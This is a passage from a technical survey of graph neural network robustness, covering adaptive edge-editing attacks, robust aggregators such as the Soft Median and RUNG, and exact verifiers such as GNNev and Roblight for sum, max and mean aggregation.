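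The same weakness affects tests of defences. Against the Jaccard method, for example, an attack designed for an undefended network wastes edits on edges between dissimilar nodes, which the defence deletes. An adaptive attack considers only edges the defence would keep. When Mujkanovic and colleagues designed adaptive attacks for seven popular defences, most were little or no better than an undefended GCN.

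Ngo and colleagues used transferred attacks to compare GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA. Each attack method used the same substitute network whichever network was being tested. PR-BCD, whose substitute was a GCN, outperformed a simpler gradient attack against GCNs but not against the other three networks. In evasion attacks limited to one edit, the most effective method against PNA on both PubMed and CiteSeer was a simple baseline that chooses edits by degree and attributes, without gradients. The more elaborate attacks had therefore missed edits that harm PNA, and such results cannot show how PNA compares with the other networks against an adversary who targets it directly.

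## Aggregators built to resist outlying neighbours

Some estimators from robust statistics largely ignore a minority of values far from the rest. If a network aggregates with one of these instead of a mean, an inserted edge from a very different node should barely change the result. Early tests showed large gains in robustness, but attacks designed for the new aggregators later reduced those gains.

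### Median, trimmed mean and medoid

A node has four neighbours with the vectors (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0). Each entry takes the values {0, 1, 1, 2} across the neighbours, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, and the mean is (1, 1). An adversary inserts an edge from a node with the vector (6, 6), which moves the mean to (2, 2).

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each entry separately, or the average of the middle two, and stays at (1, 1) after the insertion. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest values in each entry and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end turns {0, 1, 1, 2, 6} into {1, 1, 2}, so the result moves from (1, 1) to (1.33, 1.33). The trimmed mean withstands only as many outliers as it trims, so a second insertion of (6, 6) raises it to 2.5 in each entry, close to the plain mean's 2.67. Chen and colleagues recommended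 the median and the trimmed mean as replacements for the GCN's weighted mean.

The median treats each entry separately, so it can produce a vector unlike any neighbour. For example, the median of the neighbours (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0). The medoid avoids this by selecting the neighbour with the smallest summed distance to the others. In the two-dimensional example with the outlier, the medoid is (1, 1), with a summed distance of 10.49, compared with 28.50 for the outlier.

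### Soft Medoid and Soft Median

The medoid passes gradient only to the neighbour it selects, which makes it awkward to train with. In 2020, Geisler and colleagues therefore introduced the Soft Medoid, a weighted average in which central neighbours count most. If D_i is the summed distance from neighbour i to the others, its weight is

exp(−D_i / T) / sum over all neighbours q of exp(−D_q / T).

The temperature T controls how sharply the weights favour central neighbours. As T approaches zero, the Soft Medoid becomes the medoid, and as T grows without limit, it becomes the mean. The example gives these weights:

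| Neighbour | Summed distance | Weight, T = 1 | Weight, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 12.46 | 7.8% | 22.2% |
| (1, 1) | 10.49 | 56.2% | 27.0% |
| (1, 2) | 11.05 | 31.9% | 25.5% |
| (2, 0) | 13.10 | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| (6, 6) | 28.50 | 0.0% | 4.5% |

Even at T = 10, the outlier has less than a quarter of the 20% it gets in a plain mean.

The Soft Medoid needs the distance between every pair of neighbours, or 4,950 distances for a node with 100 neighbours. The Soft Median, which Geisler and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs only 100. It computes the coordinate-wise median, then weights each neighbour by exp(−c_i / (T√k)), where c_i is the neighbour's distance from that median and k is the number of entries in each feature vector. It then divides the weights by their total so that they sum to one.

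| Aggregator | Before | After inserting (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Trimmed mean | (1, 1) | (1.33, 1.33) |
| Median | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Medoid | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Soft Medoid, T = 1 | (0.88, 1.12) | (0.96, 1.28) |
| Soft Medoid, T = 10 | (0.97, 1.03) | (1.21, 1.27) |
| Soft Median, T = 1 | (0.95, 1.05) | (0.96, 1.07) |

### What a breakdown point of one half guarantees

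The median, the medoid and both soft versions have a breakdown point of about one half, so an adversary who controls a minority of the inputs cannot push the output arbitrarily far. The soft versions keep this breakdown point at any finite temperature, even though they nearly equal the mean at high temperatures.

The proof by Geisler and colleagues depends on how fast an outlier's weight falls with distance. Suppose c clean neighbours share one vector and m outliers share another, at distance p from the first. Each outlier's Soft Medoid weight, relative to a clean neighbour's, is exp(−(c − m)·p/T). When c exceeds m, this weight shrinks faster than p grows, so a very distant outlier has almost no effect. With four clean neighbours, one outlier and T = 10, the outlier moves the output most, by about 0.28, at a distance of about 3.6. At distance 10, it moves the output by only 0.12. An adversary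 who knows the aggregator would therefore choose moderately unusual neighbours. When m equals c, the weights are equal and the Soft Medoid is the mean. When m exceeds c, the clean neighbours lose their weight instead.

Real edge edits cause only bounded shifts in an aggregator's output, but a bounded shift can still change a prediction. Geisler and colleagues therefore call the breakdown point an indicator of robustness and not a proof. When they attacked a trained network with a budget of 25% of the edges, the Soft Median's output moved only 20% less than the GCN's weighted sum.

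The guarantee also covers only one aggregation step. In a two-layer network, an adversary can edit the edges of most of a node's neighbours. These edits change most of the vectors the node aggregates in the second layer, without adding any neighbour to the node itself.

A GCN weights its inputs unequally, and the guarantee holds only if the outliers' total weight is below that of the clean inputs. Suppose a node has three neighbours, each with 23 neighbours of its own, and an adversary connects it to two nodes that previously had one neighbour each. Only two of the node's six inputs, counting itself, are adversarial. But the GCN gives each of those two a weight of 1/√(6·3) ≈ 0.24, compared with 0.17 for the node itself and 0.08 for each old neighbour. The outliers therefore carry 53% of the total weight, so the guarantee does not apply.

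### Nodes with one or two neighbours

When a node has only two neighbours, neither is in the majority, so the median, the Soft Median and the Soft Medoid all equal the mean. If a node's only neighbour has the vector (1, 1) and an adversary adds another with the vector (6, 6), the median is (3.5, 3.5), which is also the mean. The Soft Median weights the two neighbours equally because they are equally far from the median, and the Soft Medoid does so because they are equally far from each other.

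GCN-style layers add the node's own vector to the multiset, which helps slightly. Clean inputs then stay in the majority as long as there are no more inserted edges than original neighbours. For example, a node with one neighbour has two clean inputs, which outnumber one insertion but not two.

Nodes with few neighbours also need protection the most. Ngo and colleagues averaged the results of the three strongest evasion attacks over four undefended networks. Nodes with one neighbour were misclassified 88% of the time on Cora and 84% on Citeseer, compared with 31% and 35% for nodes with ten neighbours.

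Geisler and colleagues nevertheless reported their largest gain, up to a factor of eight over a GCN, for low-degree nodes. They achieved this by giving these nodes more neighbours. Their best network first applies graph diffusion (GDC), a preprocessing step that links each node to others several edges away. GDC weights these links using personalised PageRank, which measures how often a random walk visits each node if it keeps restarting at the original one. On Cora ML and Citeseer, the Soft Medoid then aggregated the 64 inputs with the largest weights, so a node with a single edge could have dozens of inputs.

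The factor of eight therefore applies to the Soft Medoid combined with diffusion. Diffusion also helps an adversary, because random walks cross inserted edges too. One new edge can add the new neighbour's own neighbours as inputs.

### The experiments of 2020 and 2021

The 2020 experiments mainly measured certified robustness, using randomised smoothing. This method classifies many randomly edited copies of a graph, takes a vote, and derives a probabilistic guarantee that the vote would survive a given number of edits. Geisler and colleagues added up the share of nodes certified as correct under one insertion, under two insertions, and so on. A score of 0.6 could mean, for example, that 45% of nodes withstand one insertion and 15% withstand two. For Cora ML, they reported:

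| Network | Insertion score | Accuracy without smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.21 | 82.3% |
| GCN with diffusion | 0.20 | 83.5% |
| Diffusion and median | 0.32 | 80.1% |
| Diffusion and medoid | 0.51 | 72.4% |
| Diffusion and Soft Medoid, T = 1 | 0.52 | 82.3% |
| Diffusion and Soft Medoid, T = 0.5 | 0.60 | 79.5% |
| Diffusion and Soft Medoid, T = 0.2 | 0.66 | 77.0% |

The score tripled, and on Citeseer it rose by a factor of 5.5, from 0.11 to 0.60, while accuracy fell by less than one point. Among correctly classified nodes on Cora ML, the average number of edge insertions covered by the guarantee rose from 0.25 to 0.89, which is still less than one edge. For deletions, the GCN already scored 4.42, and the best Soft Medoid network reached 4.91.

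Diffusion alone did not help, so the aggregator mattered. A Soft Medoid without diffusion also scored 0.21, but at its temperature of 50 it is almost a mean, so that result is weak evidence about the aggregator's own contribution. Lowering the temperature below about 0.2 gave no further gain, possibly because the Soft Medoid then uses only one input. The networks that were more robust to edge edits were also more vulnerable to attribute changes.

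In 2021, Geisler and colleagues tested the Soft Median against attacks on the whole graph. They also used it in PPRGo, a network for very large graphs that transforms each node's attributes with an MLP and then aggregates once, using PageRank weights. The table shows accuracy on Cora ML before and after PR-BCD, the gradient attack described earlier, edited the equivalent of 10% of the edges:

| Network | Before | After |
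|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7% | 64.5% |
| GCN with diffusion | 84.2% | 67.4% |
| Diffusion and Soft Medoid | 81.9% | 76.1% |
| Diffusion and Soft Median | 82.4% | 75.2% |
| PPRGo | 82.6% | 70.0% |
| PPRGo and Soft Median | 82.1% | 77.0% |

Under attack, replacing the aggregator added 7 to 9 points, while diffusion alone added 3 and PPRGo's architecture added 5.5. However, the comparison is biased against the GCN, because the other networks were tested only on edits designed to attack the GCN.

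The single-node experiments on larger graphs were a harder test because PR-BCD attacked each network directly. On Papers100M, a citation graph with 111 million nodes, the adversary could edit a number of edges up to a quarter of the target's degree. The attack succeeded on around 90% of targets with the ordinary PPRGo and 30% with the Soft Median. On the Products graph, with a budget of half the target's degree, the Soft Median reduced the success rate from 90% to 1%.

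### What adaptive attacks left

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences in their 2023 study and attacked seven that represented the main strategies. The Soft Median with diffusion was their example of robust aggregation. Its designers were among the few who had already tried attacking their own defence directly, but the new attacks still lowered the estimate of its robustness.

One reason for the difference was a preprocessing step that removes weak diffusion links. Links below the threshold have no gradient, so an attacker cannot tell from the gradient that strengthening them would do harm. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore switched the threshold off only during the search for harmful edits. They also tuned each defence to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy, so that bad settings could not explain a poor result.

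The tests used Cora ML and Citeseer, with five data splits. Attacks on the whole graph could edit up to 15% of the edges. Attacks on single nodes covered 120 targets per split, with degrees from 1 to 25, and had budgets of up to twice the target's degree. The score for whole-graph attacks was the model's accuracy lead over an MLP that ignores the edges, summed over budgets up to the point where the two were equally accurate. If the model's accuracy fell below the MLP's, discarding the graph would be the better defence.

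Averaged over the seven defences and the different settings, adaptive attacks reduced the robustness scores by 40%. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN under whole-graph attacks. GRAND, which trains on randomly blanked attributes, and the robust aggregator kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their original papers had reported. (The text names a "Soft-Medoid-GCN" here, apparently meaning the Soft Median network it tested.)

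Edge deletions were unusually effective against the Soft Median. This fits the theory, since the breakdown point does not cover deletions. Removing clean neighbours also means that fewer insertions are needed to outnumber those that remain. Attacks on a GCN tend to favour insertions, which the Soft Median resists best, so edits transferred from a GCN would mostly miss its weakness to deletions.

### Bias that grows with every inserted edge

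In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) ran their own adaptive attacks on single nodes in Cora ML and Citeseer. The Soft Median, ElasticGNN and TWIRLS had very similar results, and all three clearly beat the GCN. As the attack budget grew, however, they fell below an MLP that ignores the graph.

The paper traces both findings to one property. Each of the three networks approximately minimises the absolute differences between linked nodes' vectors, whereas a GCN in effect minimises squared differences. With squared differences, a neighbour's pull grows in proportion to its distance, which is why one outlier can move a mean so far. With absolute differences, every neighbour pulls equally hard, so a single outlier does little damage, but each additional one adds the same pull. Hou and colleagues call the accumulated shift estimation bias.

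Their alternative, RUNG, uses a penalty that stops growing once two nodes are far enough apart. For a difference of size y, the penalty is

ρ(y) = y − y²/(2γ) if y < γ, and γ/2 otherwise.

Statisticians know this function as the minimax concave penalty. Its slope, which determines the pull, is 1 − y/γ up to the threshold γ and zero beyond it. A sufficiently distant neighbour therefore has no influence at all. The following table applies the three penalties to the neighbour values {0, 1, 1, 2}, with γ = 4, as an adversary inserts more neighbours with the value 6:

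| Inserted neighbours | Squared (mean) | Absolute (median) | RUNG's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 6 |

The median drifts well before outliers make up half of the neighbours. The estimate under RUNG's penalty does not move until then, but it then jumps all the way to the outliers. The point at which it jumps also depends on the threshold γ. With γ = 3, it jumps at three inserted neighbours, because their three identical values are closer together than the four scattered ones.

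The full network chooses all node vectors h_i at once to minimise

sum over edges (i, j) of ρ(‖h_i/√d_i − h_j/√d_j‖) + λ · sum over nodes i of ‖h_i − h_i(0)‖²,

where d_i is a node's degree and h_i(0) is its vector before aggregation. The second term keeps each node close to its own starting vector, and λ sets how strongly. Each layer performs one step of the minimisation. It computes a weight for every edge from the current difference y, proportional to 1/y − 1/γ below the threshold and zero above it. It then replaces each node's vector with a weighted combination of its neighbours' vectors and its own starting vector.

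In a simulation, Hou and colleagues sampled clean points around (0, 0) and outliers around (8, 8). The estimate based on absolute differences moved away from the true centre as the share of outliers rose, while the estimate based on RUNG's penalty stayed close to it. They also report that RUNG was considerably more robust than earlier defences under adaptive attack and kept its clean accuracy.

An adversary might respond to this penalty by adding edges to nodes of another class whose vectors are fairly similar to the target's, because outliers beyond γ have no effect and the pull is strongest for small differences. The simulation does not test this attack, since its outliers are far away. The penalty also does not restore clean edges that the adversary deletes.

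### The May 2026 benchmark

In May 2026, Ngo and colleagues published an independent comparison of nine defences, based on 453,461 training runs. Two of the nine, ElasticGNN and RUNG, use robust aggregation. The benchmark does not include the Soft Medoid or the Soft Median. The researchers first tuned each network's settings on unedited data, then allowed the attacks one to five edits per target.

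The table gives misclassification rates under evasion with one edit, averaged over the seven attacks. Linked papers in Cora and Citeseer usually share a class, while linked pages in the Wikipedia networks Squirrel and Chameleon usually do not.

| Network | Cora | Citeseer | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 26.7% | 25.4% | 38.9% | 36.9% |
| GNNGuard | 7.4% | 3.9% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
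| GRAND | 16.3% | 20.5% | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| RUNG | 18.6% | 18.6% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| ElasticGNN | 22.5% | 21.3% | 15.6% | 13.0% |

On the citation graphs, GNNGuard did best by a wide margin. It keeps the usual aggregator but reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes. RUNG and GRAND were close with one edit, and the paper ranks GRAND second in one place and RUNG second in another. They were further apart with five edits, when the averages over evasion and poisoning were 17.6% for GNNGuard, 33.2% for RUNG, 40.9% for GRAND and 43.9% for ElasticGNN. RUNG's average leaves out PubMed, where its experiments exceeded the 120-hour limit.

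ElasticGNN, which penalises absolute differences, fell further behind RUNG as the budget grew. This is consistent with the argument about bias, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

RUNG was also slow to train. It took 131 seconds on Cora, compared with 5 for ElasticGNN and 2 for GNNGuard. On PubMed it took over an hour, compared with 9 seconds for ElasticGNN and 4 for GNNGuard.

This ranking applies to adversaries who do not know the defence. Ngo and colleagues also ran a version of PR-BCD directly against defended networks and saw only marginal differences, but they deliberately left out attacks built to circumvent a particular defence's mechanism. The 2023 study used such attacks on seven defences, including GNNGuard, which was not one of the two that kept a gain. GNNGuard's first place in the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of worst-case robustness.

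### The cost of ignoring a minority

An aggregator cannot distinguish adversarial outliers from informative ones. Suppose again that each neighbour is a clean account (C) or a flagged one (F). The median of {C, C, C, F, F} is the same as that of {C, C, C, C, C}. Transforming the vectors first does not help, because with only two kinds of neighbour each entry's median always comes from the majority. The mean and the maximum both separate these neighbourhoods. The median can be used to check whether most neighbours are flagged, but not whether any are or whether at least a third are. Like the mean, it also discards the number of neighbours.

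The soft versions keep part of the minority's signal. With C as (1, 0) and F as (0, 1), the two flagged accounts have 40% of the weight in the mean, 20% in the Soft Median at T = 1 and 14% in the Soft Medoid at T = 1. At T = 0.2, their Soft Medoid weight is below 0.1%. Lowering the temperature therefore increases resistance to outliers by discarding information, which may explain part of the accuracy loss on Cora ML. Not all defences lose accuracy, however. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that more accurate defences also tended to be more robust.

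On graphs whose linked nodes usually differ in class, the median and its soft versions can suppress useful information because they compare neighbours with one another. If a node's neighbours all belong to the same other class, they form a majority and the aggregator keeps them. A GCN-style layer aggregates the node's own vector together with its neighbours', so in this case it suppresses the node's own vector as the outlier. A layer with separate weights for that vector avoids this. If the neighbours belong to many classes, the aggregator discards the smaller groups, even where the mix of classes identifies the node's class.

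RUNG and GNNGuard compare each neighbour with the node itself, so they tend to cut legitimate edges on such graphs. GNNGuard got a perfect score on Chameleon because it removed every edge, after which no edit could change a prediction. RUNG's misclassification rates below 2% on Squirrel and Chameleon may have a similar cause, since its penalty gives zero weight to any edge whose endpoints differ by more than γ. Ngo and colleagues describe those rates in one passage as the best defence and in another as a sign that RUNG generalises poorly to these graphs. Under poisoning, the rates rose to 13.6% and 12.3%, so retraining on an edited graph did change some of RUNG's predictions. A low misclassification rate on such a graph is useful only if the network also classifies unedited nodes better than an MLP that never sees the edges.

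## Proving robustness for sum, max and mean

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a better attack might succeed. For a given network, node and set of allowed edits, exact verification either proves that no allowed edit changes the prediction or finds one that does. Exact verifiers for this family of networks long handled only sum aggregation. Liu and colleagues added max and mean in their verifier GNNev, published in 2025 and revised in 2026.

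### Edits as yes-or-no variables

GNNev turns the question into a list of constraints and uses a solver to check whether any values satisfy all of them. Each fragile edge has a Boolean variable that is 1 if the adversary edits the edge and 0 otherwise. The edits must stay within the global and local budgets. GNNev leaves out nodes too far away to affect the target.

Further constraints reproduce the network's computation. In each layer, every edge from u to v makes a contribution. If the adversary cannot touch the edge, the contribution is u's value. If the edge exists and is fragile, the contribution is u's value when the Boolean variable is 0 and zero when it is 1. For an absent fragile edge, it is the other way round. The aggregated value m then has to satisfy one of these conditions:

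- Sum: m equals the total of the contributions.
- Max: m equals the largest contribution.
- Mean: d·m equals the total of the contributions, where d is the node's degree after the edits.

A deleted edge contributes a zero to the maximum. This is harmless after the first layer because σ has removed all negative values. In the first layer, however, if attributes can be negative, the max condition as printed can give 0 when the true maximum is negative. For the mean, d and m are both unknown, so their product is not linear, and GNNev needs extra constraints with a large constant to express it.

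The last constraint requires some other class to score at least as high as the predicted one. GNNev passes all the constraints to Gurobi, a commercial solver that handles problems with both Boolean and real-valued variables. If Gurobi finds a solution, the Boolean variables show which edges to edit. If it proves that no solution exists, the prediction is robust.

No known method proves robustness quickly in every case. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) shows why by turning a number puzzle into a graph. Suppose the puzzle is to find numbers among 3, 5, 8 and 9 that add up to 12. The graph has a node with five neighbours, whose values are 3, 5, 8, 9 and −12, and the adversary can delete up to four of the edges. The remaining values sum to zero only if the remaining positive numbers add up to 12, as 3 and 9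 do. A small sum network can change its prediction exactly when the sum is zero. A verifier that was fast on every graph would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. The proof also works for mean and, with a network that depends on the puzzle, for max.

### Ranges under a limited number of edits

The solver has less to search if it knows in advance that each variable lies in a narrow range. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a node that has three neighbours and could gain two more. For each neighbour's value, only a lower and an upper bound are known:

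| Neighbour | Status | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fixed | 0 | 1 |
| B | Can be deleted | 2 | 3 |
| C | Can be deleted | 3 | 5 |
| D | Can be inserted | −3 | 4 |
| E | Can be inserted | −2 | 2 |

Suppose the adversary may make s edits, with s = 1 to begin with.

For the sum, each edit changes the bound by an amount that does not depend on the other edits, so one can start from the current neighbours and apply the s most damaging edits. The lower bounds of A, B and C add up to 5. Deleting C or inserting D reduces this by 3, more than any other edit, so the lower bound is 2. The upper bounds add up to 9, and inserting D raises this to 13. This rule comes from *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), whose verifier SCIP-MPNN handles sum aggregation. Liu and colleagues' restatement, taken literally,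 gives a lower bound of 0, because it adds C at its lower bound of 3 and then subtracts it at its upper bound of 5. The resulting range is still valid but wider than necessary.

For the maximum, the upper bound is the highest upper bound of any current or possible neighbour, which is 5. To make the maximum as low as possible, the adversary deletes the s deletable neighbours with the highest lower bounds. Deleting C leaves A and B, so the lower bound is 2. Insertions cannot lower a maximum unless the node has lost all its other neighbours. Nodes that the adversary can isolate need special cases because an empty neighbourhood counts as zero.

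The mean is harder because an edit also changes the number that the total is divided by. The effect of one edit then depends on the others, which becomes visible with s = 2:

| Edits | Lower bound of the mean | Upper bound of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5/3 = 1.67 | 9/3 = 3 |
| One deletion | 2/2 = 1 | 6/2 = 3 |
| One insertion | 2/4 = 0.5 | 13/4 = 3.25 |
| Two deletions | 0/1 = 0 | 1/1 = 1 |
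| One deletion, one insertion | −1/3 = −0.33 | 10/3 = 3.33 |
| Two insertions | 0/5 = 0 | 15/5 = 3 |

Deleting B on its own leaves the upper bound at 3, but once D is present, deleting B raises it from 3.25 to 3.33. No fixed ranking of the edits can account for this, because the effect of one edit depends on the others. If the numbers of deletions and insertions are each fixed, however, the degree is fixed too, and the mean is lowest when the total is lowest. GNNev therefore picks the best edits for each pair of counts and takes the extreme over all pairs within the budget. It can skip some pairs because, for a given number of deletions, the upper bound rises with further insertions up to some point and then only falls.

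The ranges for one edit are much narrower than ranges that ignore the budget:

| Aggregator | Ignoring the budget | One edit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −5 to 15 | 2 to 13 |
| Max | −3 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Mean | −1.67 to 3.33 | 0.5 to 3.25 |

Liu and colleagues prove that their ranges for max and mean are as narrow as possible, meaning that some allowed edit and some allowed values reach each end.

### From one layer to the next

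That proof covers a single entry at a single node, and the ranges become too wide when the network combines entries. In the first worked example, node v has neighbours (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (4, 3), with mean aggregation and one allowed deletion. The first entry of the mean then lies between 1.33 and 2.67, and the second between 0.33 and 1.33. The first class's score is 1 plus the first entry minus the second, so it is at least 1. The second class's score is the second entry minus 2, so it is at most −0.67. The prediction for v is therefore robust, with a margin of at least 1.67.

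The true worst margin is 2.33. The calculation misses this value because it assumes two different deletions at once. The first entry is lowest without (4, 3), and the second is highest without one of the (2, 0) neighbours. Lu and colleagues reduce this error by multiplying each neighbour's vector by W₂ before aggregating. In the example, the neighbours become (2, 0), (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, 3), and the same calculation gives the exact margin, 2.33. This change of order is valid for sum and mean but not for max, because the maximum of the multiplied vectors generally differs from the maximum multiplied by W₂.

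In deeper networks, each layer's ranges serve as input to the next, and the adversary appears to use the whole budget again at each node. If the ranges alone do not show whether the network is robust, the solver is needed to determine it.

GNNev gives the solver one layer at a time, starting with the last. The first problem includes only the target's final computation, and the vectors that enter it may take any values within their ranges, including combinations the real network can't produce. If even this looser problem has no solution, the prediction is robust and GNNev stops. Otherwise, it adds the constraints for the next layer back and tries again, reusing the solver's earlier results. Once all layers are included, the problem is exact, and any solution is a real attack.

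Going layer by layer saves time because a target with only three neighbours may have hundreds of nodes within three steps. Liu and colleagues compared this method with solving everything at once, allowing two edge deletions. On the robust nodes of CiteSeer with mean aggregation, going layer by layer was faster for 82% of them and cut the average time from 10.1 to 7.8 seconds. With max aggregation on Cora, it barely changed the average time over all nodes.

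### What GNNev found

Liu and colleagues trained three-layer GraphSAGE networks with each aggregator on Cora, CiteSeer and four other datasets. Amazon and Yelp are graphs of users and reviews with fraud labels. MUTAG and ENZYMES contain small biochemical graphs, which the network classifies as wholes. The accuracies on unedited test data were close:

| Aggregator | Cora | CiteSeer | Amazon | Yelp | MUTAG | ENZYMES |
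|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 81.0% | 71.7% | 96.0% | 79.1% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Max | 80.4% | 72.4% | 96.2% | 79.0% | 77.8% | 68.3% |
| Mean | 81.4% | 72.6% | 97.6% | 80.5% | 88.9% | 71.7% |

The only large gap, on MUTAG, is a difference of two graphs in a test set of about 18. Fraud is rare in the Amazon and Yelp datasets, so accuracy on them is a poor measure of how well a network detects it.

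The mean networks had the highest or joint-highest accuracy on every dataset, but they were much less robust to deletions than the sum and max networks on Cora, CiteSeer and Amazon. According to the timing tables, with two deletions allowed, the mean network's prediction was robust for 1,200 of Cora's 2,708 nodes, compared with 1,943 for sum and 1,939 for max. The mean networks were noticeably less robust to insertions only on Amazon. For every aggregator, most predictions that failed did so within three edits.

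These counts include only nodes whose predicted class beats every other class. SCIP-MPNN checks only one competing class per node, which is an easier test, and 2,404 Cora nodes pass it with sum aggregation. The number of competing classes checked therefore affects the count more here than the choice between sum and max.

On the fraud data, GNNev found that adding a single edge to one Amazon user stopped the network from classifying that user as fraudulent. Changing the length of the username had the same effect. Letting that length vary between 1 and 10 changed the mean network's prediction for 29.1% of the nodes tested. When Liu and colleagues let a single attribute take any value between the lowest and highest in the data, up to 75.8% of predictions changed. On Yelp, 13 of the 32 attributes were each enough to change half of the predictions. These attribute tests covered only mean networks,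 so they do not show whether sum or max would have been more robust.

### Reasons to doubt the ranking

The experiment is not enough to show that the mean is the worst aggregator when edges are deleted. Liu and colleagues report only one trained network for each aggregator and dataset, so the gap could partly reflect chance variation in training. They also do not compare the networks' margins. If the correct class leads only narrowly, even a small change in the aggregator's output can change the prediction.

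With one deletion on Cora, the ranges in the last layer had an average width of 92 for sum, 51 for max and 42 for mean. On Amazon, the widths were 2,009, 526 and 227. The mean networks were the least robust even though their ranges were the narrowest. The widths only limit how far the scores can move, but they make it plausible that the mean networks were less robust because they had smaller margins.

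The choice of test nodes also puts the mean at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues tested 1,000 correctly classified nodes from each of Amazon and Yelp, each with 2 to 200 nodes in its three-step neighbourhood. Amazon has about 29 edges per node, so the upper limit excludes many well-connected users, for whom one edit changes the mean least. The tests on Cora and CiteSeer have no such filter, but nodes in those datasets average only 2.0 and 1.4 incoming edges.

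The insertion results are even weaker. For each node in the four large graphs, Liu and colleagues drew one random absent edge pointing to it and let the adversary insert only these edges. A target could therefore gain only one neighbour directly, and the adversary could not choose which. By contrast, the exhaustive search by Chen and colleagues tried every possible new neighbour. Liu and colleagues' robustness proofs are exact, but they cover very little of what an adversary could do. Hojny and colleagues do not attempt insertions on graphs of this size, because allowing them makes the set of possible graphs too large.

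### Roblight: quick checks in place of a solver

Lu and colleagues trained their own networks, which allows a second look at the ranking. Their verifier, Roblight, replaces the general-purpose solver with a search designed for graph networks. It begins by treating every fragile edge as undecided and runs two checks:

1. It computes the prediction with all undecided edges in their original state. If the class has changed, it has found an attack.
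2. It passes ranges through the layers. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no choice of the undecided edges can change the prediction.

If neither check gives an answer, Roblight picks an undecided edge, preferably close to the target, and splits the problem into two cases. In one, the adversary edits the edge, which uses one unit of the budget. In the other, the edge stays as it was. Roblight then repeats the checks in each case. Once the budget is used up or every edge is decided, Roblight can compute the prediction directly, so the final answer is exact.

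In the worst case, the search has to go through every combination of edges, which could take about two million rounds of checks for 20 fragile edges. On Cora, the number of rounds grew roughly as 2^(0.3·(|F| + 1)), where |F| is the number of fragile edges, which gives about 80 rounds for 20 edges. This growth rate comes from tasks that even a version of the search without any shortcuts could finish.

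Lu and colleagues compared Roblight with GNNev on four-layer networks. The table covers all 2,708 Cora nodes with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions, or 10,832 tasks per aggregator, with a limit of 300 seconds per task:

| Aggregator | Solved by Roblight | Average time | Solved by GNNev | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10,826 | 0.22 s | 8,122 | 23.3 s |
| Max | 10,813 | 0.36 s | 7,092 | 93.6 s |
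| Mean | 10,832 | 0.11 s | 7,473 | 24.0 s |

The averages include only solved tasks, which makes GNNev look better than it is because it left the harder tasks unfinished. Both tools are slowest with max. Roblight is slower with max because it cannot multiply by W₂ before aggregating.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Roblight is faster than GNNev, but point out that it handles only structural edits, whereas GNNev can also let attributes vary. They add that solvers of the kind GNNev uses can produce a proof record that others can check. Many practical networks are too large for either tool. Lu and colleagues know of no exact results for networks with more than four layers and 32 entries per hidden vector.

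### The ranking with other networks

In the networks of Lu and colleagues, the mean's disadvantage disappears. The table gives the share of all nodes proved robust to two deletions:

| Dataset and networks | Sum | Max | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, three layers (Liu and colleagues) | 71.8% | 71.6% | 44.3% |
| Cora, four layers (Lu and colleagues) | 65.6% | 68.3% | 67.1% |
| CiteSeer, three layers (Liu and colleagues) | 82.0% | 76.8% | 46.2% |
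| CiteSeer, four layers (Lu and colleagues) | 78.0% | 79.0% | 78.2% |

With max aggregation, GNNev timed out on about 3% of the CiteSeer nodes, so the true share could be as high as 79.9%. This does not affect the comparison with mean aggregation.

The two sets of networks differ in depth, training time and random data splits, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters. Lu and colleagues do not report repeated training runs or their networks' accuracy, so their result is no better evidence that the aggregators are equal. But the mean's deficit of more than 25 percentage points disappears in a similar network on the same graph, so it is hard to attribute to the mean itself.

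Three smaller graphs, Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, in which linked nodes often differ in class, add to the doubt. With two edge deletions, mean was the most robust on Cornell, where 62% of nodes were robust, compared with 54% for max and 43% for sum. Max was the most robust on Texas and Wisconsin, with 75% on each. Sum was the least robust on all three graphs, though by less than a percentage point on Wisconsin.

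The biochemical graphs give the best evidence on insertions because they are small enough for the adversary to insert or delete any edge. With one edit allowed, the mean network's prediction was robust for 111 of the 188 MUTAG graphs, compared with 53 for sum and 3 for max. On ENZYMES, the counts out of 600 were 183 for mean, 109 for sum and 49 for max. Mean also had the most robust predictions with two edits, but with five, almost no predictions were robust. On ENZYMES, with at most one edit per node, max had 15 robust predictions, mean 9 and sum 3, though Roblight left some graphs undecided.

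Both papers found that predictions that can fail usually do so after only a few edge edits. Roblight can compute the largest number of deletions that each prediction withstands. Among the Cora nodes for which such a limit exists and Roblight found it, between 86% and 89% failed within three deletions, depending on the aggregator. For more than half of all Cora nodes, no number of deletions changed the predicted class, but this is weaker evidence of robustness because it includes any nodes that had no incoming edges to delete.

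### Beyond the three aggregators

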